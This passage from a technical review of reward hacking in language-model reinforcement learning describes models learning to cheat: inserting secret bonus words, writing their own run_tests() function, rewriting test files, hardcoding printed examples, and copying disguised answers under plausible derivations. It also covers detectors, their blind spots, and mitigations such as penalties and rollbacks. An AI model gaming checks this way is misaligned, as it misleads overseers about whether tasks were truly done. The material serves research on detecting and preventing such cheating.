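The researchers planted a known exploit. The model had to write short texts, and its reward was

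(1 − w) × score for the task + w × bonus for a secret word

The prompt never mentioned the bonus. In one set of runs, the task was a story about an ancient forest and only the secret word changed:

| Secret word | Share of stories with it before training | Steps until half had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
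| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Words that were more common at the start took over sooner, but rare words could also spread. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% of stories when the run ended at step 100. The lowest three starting rates are very uncertain because they match counts of one, two and three stories out of 640, so the table shows little about how the delay grows for very rare exploits.

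Task difficulty also mattered. In other runs the secret word was "silver" and the model had to follow rules about length, punctuation and wording. When it earned task points only by meeting every rule at once, which it almost never did, the word appeared in half of the texts after 38 steps. With seven rules and points for each one, reaching half took 77 steps. Prime Intellect's explanation is that the bonus has most influence when the model can't improve its task score, either because the task is too hard or because the score is already perfect. Even a ban on the letter "v", which "silver" contains, made the exploit more attractive by making the task harder.

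However, a prompt's effect on a small model may not predict its effect on a larger one. Telling the 1-billion-parameter model that it could optimise for any scoring pattern brought the takeover forward from step 64 to step 51. A 3-billion-parameter model was taken over at step 66 without this permission, but was not taken over within 100 steps when given it.

Larger models can also find exploits that smaller ones can't, as happened with the cars that stopped on the ramp. So not seeing an exploit in a small run is weaker evidence than seeing one.

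### SimHack: simulating a run from smaller ones

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) use small runs to fit a simulator of a larger run. They use it to predict the onset of cheating, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts cheat.

They recorded 325 GRPO runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Code earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing either the real tests or a weaker check with a loophole. There were two loopholes:

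- In 305 runs, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but didn't show the function. The model could write its own version, and the weaker check would use it.
- In the other 20 runs, the weaker check used only the examples printed in the prompt, so the model could write code that returned those answers and nothing else.

SimHack contains no language model. For every problem, it stores the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, cheat or do something else. A simulation has these steps:

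1. The researchers estimate the starting probabilities from rollouts of the model before reinforcement learning. For the first loophole, they used 1,024 rollouts per problem.
2. The simulator selects the problems that the planned run would use next, and draws the planned number of rollouts at random from their probabilities.
3. It compares each rollout's reward with the others for the same problem, as GRPO does, so a single successful cheat among 15 failures gets a strong positive signal.
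4. It updates the probabilities for every problem, including those it didn't just use. One learned effect amplifies or shrinks the changes that training has already made. Another adds new changes, so a rewarded cheat on one problem can make cheating more likely on others.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the end of the planned run.

The simulated updates follow the planned learning rate. Because the draws are random, each simulation gives a different onset, and many simulations give a range. Fitting means choosing the strengths of the learned effects so that the simulator assigns high probability to the behaviour recorded at each step of the small runs. To limit how much it has to learn, SimHack gives each problem one short list of numbers for its influence on other problems and another for their influence on it.

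For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack on ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same training plan. They then forecast eight plans for the larger model, which differed in problem order, number of rollouts per problem or learning rate. For each plan they had ten real runs. They repeatedly split these in half, and compared SimHack's forecast for one half with a forecast based on the other half:

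| Forecast from | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across plans |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same plan | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Simulations based on a smaller model beat real runs of the larger one because onset varies so much between runs that the median of five is a noisy estimate, while SimHack's median comes from 100 simulations. Its advantage nearly disappeared for early onsets. In forecasting the step that 80% of runs would get past without onset, SimHack had a loss of 7.9%, compared with 8.3% for the real runs.

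One of the eight plans, which used a lower learning rate, made both methods look more accurate than they were. Both forecast its onset with zero error, probably because none of its runs reached the halfway mark, in which case the onset counts as the last step. Without this plan, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

### How much the starting rate reveals

Deng and colleagues found that a model that cheats more often before training can take much longer to reach onset. This seems to conflict with Prime Intellect's word experiment, where a higher starting rate generally meant a faster takeover.

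The two results are compatible. In the word experiment, the model, task and training settings stayed the same, so the starting rate was the main difference between runs. In Deng and colleagues' comparisons, other things differed too. Such differences can matter, since changing only the task score in Prime Intellect's runs with "silver" roughly doubled the time to takeover.

The number of rollouts per problem is one reason the same starting rate can lead to different onsets. If a model cheats on a problem once in 100 attempts, 16 rollouts have a 15% chance of including at least one cheat for training to reinforce, and 64 have a 47% chance. Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per problem could make onset earlier.

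Problem order also had a large effect. Starting with easy problems led to an early onset of cheating, perhaps because correct solutions became too rare to compete with it once the hard problems arrived. Deng and colleagues designed other orders by hand, simulated them, and chose the four that looked best. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these four than with four ordinary orders, and the share of problems solved without cheating before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The ordinary orders included the one that started with easy problems, so the gain over the best of them would be smaller. The new orders delayed cheating but did not remove the loophole.

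### What SimHack costs and leaves out

The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and one run of the larger model took about 49. On these figures, SimHack takes less GPU time than training the larger model once per plan when there are three or more plans to compare. But estimating the starting probabilities took about a million rollouts from the larger model, roughly 20 times as many as an average run generates at the default settings. Deng and colleagues list this as one-time overhead without giving a figure, so the break-even number of plans is probably higher.

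SimHack also requires the exploit to be known in advance. Deng and colleagues knew both loopholes and had detectors for them, and the small runs used the same pool of problems as the large ones. The simulator would count a new kind of cheat as "something else", and outcomes in that category don't influence other problems in its updates. The accuracy figures come only from the run_tests() loophole. For the other loophole, they fitted SimHack separately on five small runs and compared its forecast with five large runs.

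SimHack also doesn't show at what KL weight cheating would no longer dominate. Most of the 325 runs used β = 0.001 and some used 0.01, but the eight main plans didn't vary it. The reported transfer tests changed only model size, problem order, number of rollouts and learning rate. The update rule has no input for β, so the learned effects apply to the weight used in the small runs. That could matter because Golechha and colleagues' larger Olmo model began cheating sooner at lower weights. An engineer could fit a new simulator on small runs at each β, but nobody has yet shown that the results would hold for a larger model.

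## Noticing an exploit early and changing the weights

A forecast made before training can miss an exploit or get its timing wrong, so engineers also need to watch the training run. Some measurements take almost no extra work because the training program already has the numbers. Others need a second checker, another model or access to the trained model's internals. A warning is useful only if the engineer can act on it, such as by stopping the run, going back to a saved copy of the model or changing a weight.

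### Signals that cost little

The simplest precaution is to log every term separately, because the total doesn't show which terms the points came from. As Verma notes, a model scored by a weighted sum earns the points for good form whether or not its answer is correct.

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on maths problems with equal weights on three rewards, each between 0 and 1, for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so the other two rewards together must have risen from 1.19 to 1.88, out of a possible 2. The model had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers. Someone watching only the total would have seen rapid progress.

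A correct answer in the right format and length would have scored 3, so the weights didn't make this exploit the best solution. The model learned it because the format and length points were easier to earn. Logging each term separately reveals this kind of failure within a few steps, but only if one of the terms measures what the designers want. If the only reward comes from a model that overrates flattery, there is no second term whose fall would reveal the problem.

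Answer length also dropped sharply in that run. A change in length is a good warning that a model is skipping the work or padding its answers, but it can be hard to interpret. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs with a brevity bonus, answers were half as long by step 400 with almost no loss of accuracy, and accuracy collapsed only later.

KL distance from the reference model doesn't show whether a model moved towards the task or towards an exploit. A model that raises its share of good answers from 20% to 96% has a KL of about 1.4. If it instead starts using a one-in-a-million exploit in 1% of its replies, its KL is only 0.08. At 10% of replies the KL is 1.1, still less than for the real improvement, and at half of replies it is 6.2. So an exploit that is rare in the reference model stands out in KL only after it has become common. Gao and colleagues also found KL unreliable for comparing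 optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further in KL than picking the best of several samples does.

Entropy shows whether a model's outputs are collapsing onto one answer or becoming random, and an adaptive entropy bonus can respond to either. A fall in entropy is weak evidence of an exploit, since entropy also falls when a model settles on a good method. A sharp rise is more alarming, but the text may already be deteriorating by the time it appears.

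The most informative easy-to-collect signal is the gap between the training reward and a check not used in training. Lambert says in a lecture on RLHF that the widening gap Gao and colleagues measured is the usual pattern.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where this gap is easy to measure. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it receives both its answer file and the file that tests the answer. It can cheat by rewriting the test or changing the target. The training reward depends on the test file, while a separate program checks the arithmetic.

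Only two of eight models learned to cheat when reinforcement learning started straight away. The researchers then tried fine-tuning models first, on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2% of which were cheats. They had used the standard filter of keeping solutions that passed the tests, and the cheats passed too. After this fine-tuning, several models began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two reached rates of 80% to 90%. As cheating became dominant, the true score stalled or fell.

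An exploitable checker and a secure one can also give different results when the model isn't cheating. EleutherAI logged this difference and found that many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the weaker tests had missed, so someone still has to read a sample of the flagged answers.

### Estimating the rate of a rare exploit

All these signals work only if the exploit has some visible effect. In 2026, EleutherAI tried to detect exploits while they were still too rare to show up in ordinary rollouts.

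The method uses importance sampling, which estimates the probability of a rare event by sampling from a distribution where the event is more common, then correcting with importance weights like those for rollouts from an older model. Suppose one opening line leads to a cheat half the time. The real model writes that line in 1 of every 100,000 samples, while a second model writes it in 10% of its samples. About 5% of the second model's samples would lead to a cheat. Each would count as 1/10,000 of a cheat, because the real model writes the line 10,000 times less often, so the estimate is 5 in a million.

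The samples need to lead to cheating often and still be plausible for the model under study. EleutherAI's technique for finding them, called reasoning interpolation, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on problems followed directly by cheating solutions, with no reasoning in between.
2. Let the copy write reasoning before its solutions. The fine-tuning never touched the reasoning, so it should still resemble the original model's.
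3. Give the original model the first few words of that reasoning, and let it continue from there.

EleutherAI tested this on GPT-OSS-20B and compared the copy's openings with ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by a fine-tuned model from another family. Five-word openings from the copy's reasoning led to a cheat 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Claude's. The original model was also far more likely to produce the copy's openings, which had an average log-probability of −15.8, compared with −28.8 for Claude's.

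The table compares the estimates with cheating rates that EleutherAI measured directly from thousands of attempts:

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The early estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. They were also very noisy, falling a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the real rate rose. A low estimate therefore can't show that a run is safe. Estimates can also exceed 100% because a few samples can have very large weights.

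The underestimates seem to have occurred because the first cheats were closer to accidents, which openings about cheating don't lead to. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the cheating solutions came after reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit" or "bypass", but by checkpoint 44 only 16.7% did.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI fitted a line to the first few estimates for each type of exploit and used the line's slope to predict whether the model would ever use that exploit in more than 10% of attempts. It measured these predictions by AUC, the chance that an exploit that did emerge gets a higher score than one that didn't, for which guessing gives 0.5. Reasoning interpolation scored 0.90 with estimates up to about checkpoint 5 and 1.00 with estimates up to about checkpoint 14. Claude's openings scored 0.27 and 0.52 at the same points.

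This test was much easier than the real problem. EleutherAI had trouble getting models to cheat through reinforcement learning, so it trained the model on cheating solutions by supervised fine-tuning, which gives a smoother learning curve. There were only 16 cases to classify. The exploit emerged in six, all from the model trained to cheat, and eight of the other ten came from models trained on unrelated data. The perfect score therefore shows mostly that the method can tell a model trained on exploits from one that wasn't. The fine-tuned copy also needs examples of the exploits, so the method can't be used to look for kinds of cheating nobody has thought of.

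### Asking the model about its checker

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* looks for changes in a model's knowledge that come before changes in its behaviour. In the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with three loopholes in the tests. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same problems and finished solutions, and asked whether each solution was correct, whether the checker would accept it and how a wrong one might pass. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5.

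The three abilities emerged in order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained hacking, defined as at least 25% of rollouts in two evaluations in a row, began at about step 164. The overall score, which is the share of known hacks on which the model gets at least 4 on all three questions, passed 35% near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. The 35% line was chosen to describe these curves, so a new run might need a different one.

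The score also helped predict later hacking better than the current hacking rate alone. A low rate can be misleading, as Deng and colleagues found for rates before training. Among checkpoints where under 5% of rollouts were hacks, those with low scores hacked only 5% of the time 20 steps later, while those with high scores hacked 37% of the time. Checkpoints that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had low scores reached only 25%.

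The researchers also measured each ability inside the network. They averaged the activations separately for high-scoring and low-scoring answers and used the difference as a direction. These internal signals appeared at steps 22, 43 and 96, slightly before the model's answers changed. But the directions came from a checkpoint at step 200, when hacking was already established, so an engineer couldn't have used them during that run. Directions from one run might work in another, which would make the method more practical.

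The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but one of its experiments suggests that false alarms could be a problem. At step 180, the researchers replaced the flawed reward with the true one. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the score stayed at about 73%. The model could still fool the checker but had little incentive to do so, and an alarm based on the score would have continued to go off even though hacking was now rare.

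It's also unclear how much earlier this warning comes than one from a good held-out test. In the same training run, the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. An engineer would have needed some time to recognise the peak, but the decline might have been obvious by step 124. The score has a clearer advantage over reading the model's reasoning, which left out about a third of the knowledge of exploits that direct questions revealed.

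### Gradient fingerprints

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) detect hacks that have already occurred but look like honest reasoning. In their maths task, for example, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, so the model could copy it and write a plausible derivation around it.

For each response, the method calculates the gradient, the small change to the parameters that would make the response more likely. It calculates this only for small modules added to five of the network's layers, then compresses the result into a short list of numbers called a fingerprint. A clustering program splits the fingerprints into two groups. A person or, as in the experiments, a language model inspects 16 responses from each group to decide which group contains the hacks. The method then scores a new response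 by which group its fingerprint is closer to.

Wang and colleagues measured success by F1, which is high only when a detector finds most hacks and most of the responses it flags are hacks. They compared the method with a language model that read the reasoning, and with TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short and checks how early the model can give the rewarded answer.

| Task | Fingerprints | TRACE | Reading the reasoning |
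|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | about 80% | about 60% | about 40% |
| Programming | about 80% | about 60% | about 10% |

In the maths task, fingerprints worked from the earliest checkpoints, when the other two methods reached at most 53% and 43%. The fingerprints became less accurate at around step 20, once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because the clustering program tends to make groups of similar size. This tendency could also cause errors when hacks are rare. The program always makes two groups, so in a run with almost no hacking, the person inspecting the samples has to notice that both groups are honest. F1 combines missed hacks and false alarms in one score, and the main results don't give the false-alarm rate separately.

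### Stopping and going back

The easiest response to a warning is to stop the run and keep the best checkpoint. Choosing that checkpoint requires a held-out check, since the training reward is usually highest at the last one. With several rewards, the right time to stop for one may be too early or too late for another, because each stops being a good guide at a different level (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*).

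Another option is to go back to an early checkpoint and continue differently. Wang and colleagues returned to a checkpoint from before hacking took over, at step 10 for maths and step 20 for programming. They sampled new answers, kept those that earned the reward, filtered out suspected hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest. These are the resulting accuracies, with hacks counted as wrong in the first two columns:

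| | Maths | Programming | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run continued | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Early checkpoint | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Retrained on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Retrained after filtering with TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Retrained after filtering with fingerprints | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Trained without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% | not applicable |

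For maths, most of the recovery came from going back. Filtering with fingerprints added another 6.6 percentage points, although 12% of the answers it kept were still hacks. For programming, going back and then retraining without a good filter was worse than going back alone. Accuracy on both tasks stayed well below that of training without the loophole.

Correcting the reward and continuing to train the current model seems riskier than returning to an early checkpoint. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, 80 steps of training with the true reward nearly eliminated hacking. But after the researchers restored the flawed reward, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. If the corrected reward still has a similar loophole, the later model may find it much faster than the early checkpoint would.

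### Weights that move during training

An engineer can also let a weight change during training. For the KL penalty, this usually means choosing a target KL instead of a fixed β. Moskovitz and colleagues' training program raises β when the KL is above the target and lowers it when the KL is below.

This solves some of the problems with written coefficients. If someone doubles every reward, the model moves further away, and the program raises β until the distance is back on target. But the engineer still has to choose the target distance. In the flattery example, the model gives the good answer 96% of the time with a target KL of 1.6, but flatters in four replies out of five with a target of 5.3.

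Other methods shift weight between rewards. Yuan and colleagues' method gives more weight to a reward that lags behind the others, fluctuates or has stopped improving. With fixed equal weights, training lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on three maths tests from 55.9% to 37.5%. With adjusted weights, training raised it to 60.7%, although only 70% of answers were in the right format, compared with 94% under fixed weights. Adjusting the weights improved a weaker 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by less than three percentage points over fixed weights.

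*JudgePanel* (2026) sets a target for each reward and gives more weight to the rewards furthest below their targets, which also worked better than fixed weights. Both methods depend on the lagging reward being worth increasing. In Yuan and colleagues' maths runs the lagging reward was accuracy, but if it had been a term with a loophole, the same rule would have pushed the model towards the exploit.

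### Constraints with learned multipliers

With a constraint, the designer specifies what level of a term is enough instead of choosing its weight. The training program then adjusts the weight, called a multiplier, raising it when the model misses the required level and lowering it when the model does better than required.

For the robot vacuum in the carpeted flat, requiring a minimum battery charge made honest cleaning the highest-scoring behaviour, which no choice of weight could do. But the result still depends on where the minimum is set. At zero, the robot tips out its bin, and at anything above 0.20, it has to sit on its charger. The designers therefore still need to know roughly how much charge the robot has left when it cleans honestly.

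Moskovitz and colleagues looked for such limits in a small dialogue model, GPT-2, with two rewards. One measured word overlap with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the right intent, such as asking a question. They trained the model to maximise each reward alone and recorded its "proxy point", the level beyond which more reward meant lower quality. They measured quality with an average of other automatic measures instead of human ratings. Because the rewards were correlated, the best pair of levels for both together differed from the two separate proxy points.

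Their main methods keep the model as close as possible to the reference model while requiring each reward to reach its limit. In one version, the limit is a minimum, so a reward's multiplier can fall to zero once the reward reaches it. The reward may still drift past its proxy point as training improves the other reward. A stricter version requires each reward to stay at its limit. In that version, the multiplier can become negative, so that training pushes the reward back down.

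Finding the limits for a constraint takes several full runs and a trusted, held-out measure of quality. Moskovitz and colleagues also describe a search that adjusts the limits within one run, which uses less compute but still needs regular checks against that measure.

Learned multipliers can also react too slowly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reused the method and found that the formula for keeping multipliers between −1 and 1 left them too high for too long after the model had met its limits. Clipping them to that range instead avoided this.

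Some weights usually stay fixed. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which the algorithm learns a multiplier for each hard limit, but the designers choose the weights on the other rewards and the β on the KL penalty.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises a more basic objection, which is that learned multipliers guarantee good behaviour only on average over training. The robot that alternates between its two exploits, for example, meets its battery limit on average but never cleans. The paper instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only while the model breaks the limit. In the carpeted flat, with a limit of 0.20, the robot's score would be

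T − λ × (any shortfall below 0.20)

Tipping out the bin scores 1.00 − 0.20λ, honest cleaning scores 0.60, and sitting on the charger scores 0.10. Extra charge adds nothing to the score, so increasing λ doesn't make sitting on the charger more rewarding. The designers still have to choose a weight, but honest cleaning is the best of the three for every λ above 2.

GRPO complicates changing the weights because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that if a program combines the reward and the penalties before this division, each multiplier is in effect multiplied by the standard deviation of its own term and divided by that of the total. Suppose the model breaks a rule in 1% of rollouts and solves the task in half of them. The standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.50, so with equal multipliers,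 the rule has only a fifth of the task's weight after rescaling. Raising one multiplier also changes the standard deviation of the total, and therefore the effective weight of every other term.

Girgis and colleagues therefore rescale each term separately before applying the multipliers. This doesn't optimise the exact original constrained objective, but it was more stable in their tests. In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or running its battery low, with a limit of 1% for each kind of failure. Stating limits as failure rates is convenient because designers often know better how many failures they can accept than how many points to deduct for each one.

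### Penalising or discarding flagged rollouts

If a detector can flag individual rollouts, the training program can either penalise them by subtracting points or discard them from the update. A benchmark from 2025 compared the two on Qwen3-4B and the run_tests() loophole, with three runs per setting. With perfect detection, the hacking rate was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with discarding. Across all the detectors tested, the rate exceeded 20% in four of the runs that discarded flagged rollouts, but in only one that penalised them.

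Discarding a hack removes the reward for it but doesn't discourage similar behaviour. Even with perfect detection, the model increasingly wrote its own test function alongside correct solutions, and some of these attempts later turned into full hacks. When a detector flags most of a batch, the few hacks it misses make up a larger share of what remains. But discarding does less harm when the detector wrongly flags honest work. At equal detector accuracy, discarding gave about two percentage points higher accuracy on the programming problems.

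The size of the penalty matters as much as the choice between the two methods. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used the same loophole with ten runs per setting. Code earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 for passing. If a detector catches 90% of cheats and the penalty is 3 points, a cheat earns 0.8 on average, while an honest attempt earns about 1.25 when the model solves a third of the problems. But on a problem the model can't solve, honest code earns only 0.5, so cheating still scores higher. The penalty has to exceed 3.33 points for cheating to score lower on those problems. With a penalty of 1.5 points, a cheat would earn 2.15 on average, more than the average for an honest attempt across all problems.

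Wong and colleagues set the penalty at 0.5, 1 and 2 times the reward for passing. The lowest weight did not reduce hacking, and stronger penalties reduced it more. But when the highest weight was combined with a penalty that grew with the detector's score, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers. Discarding brought no benefit when the detector was a language model judge, and some hacking remained when it was a probe on the model's activations. Wong and colleagues recommend discarding over penalising when the detector is a probe, because a detector's penalty is itself a weighted term that a model may learn to satisfy without improving.
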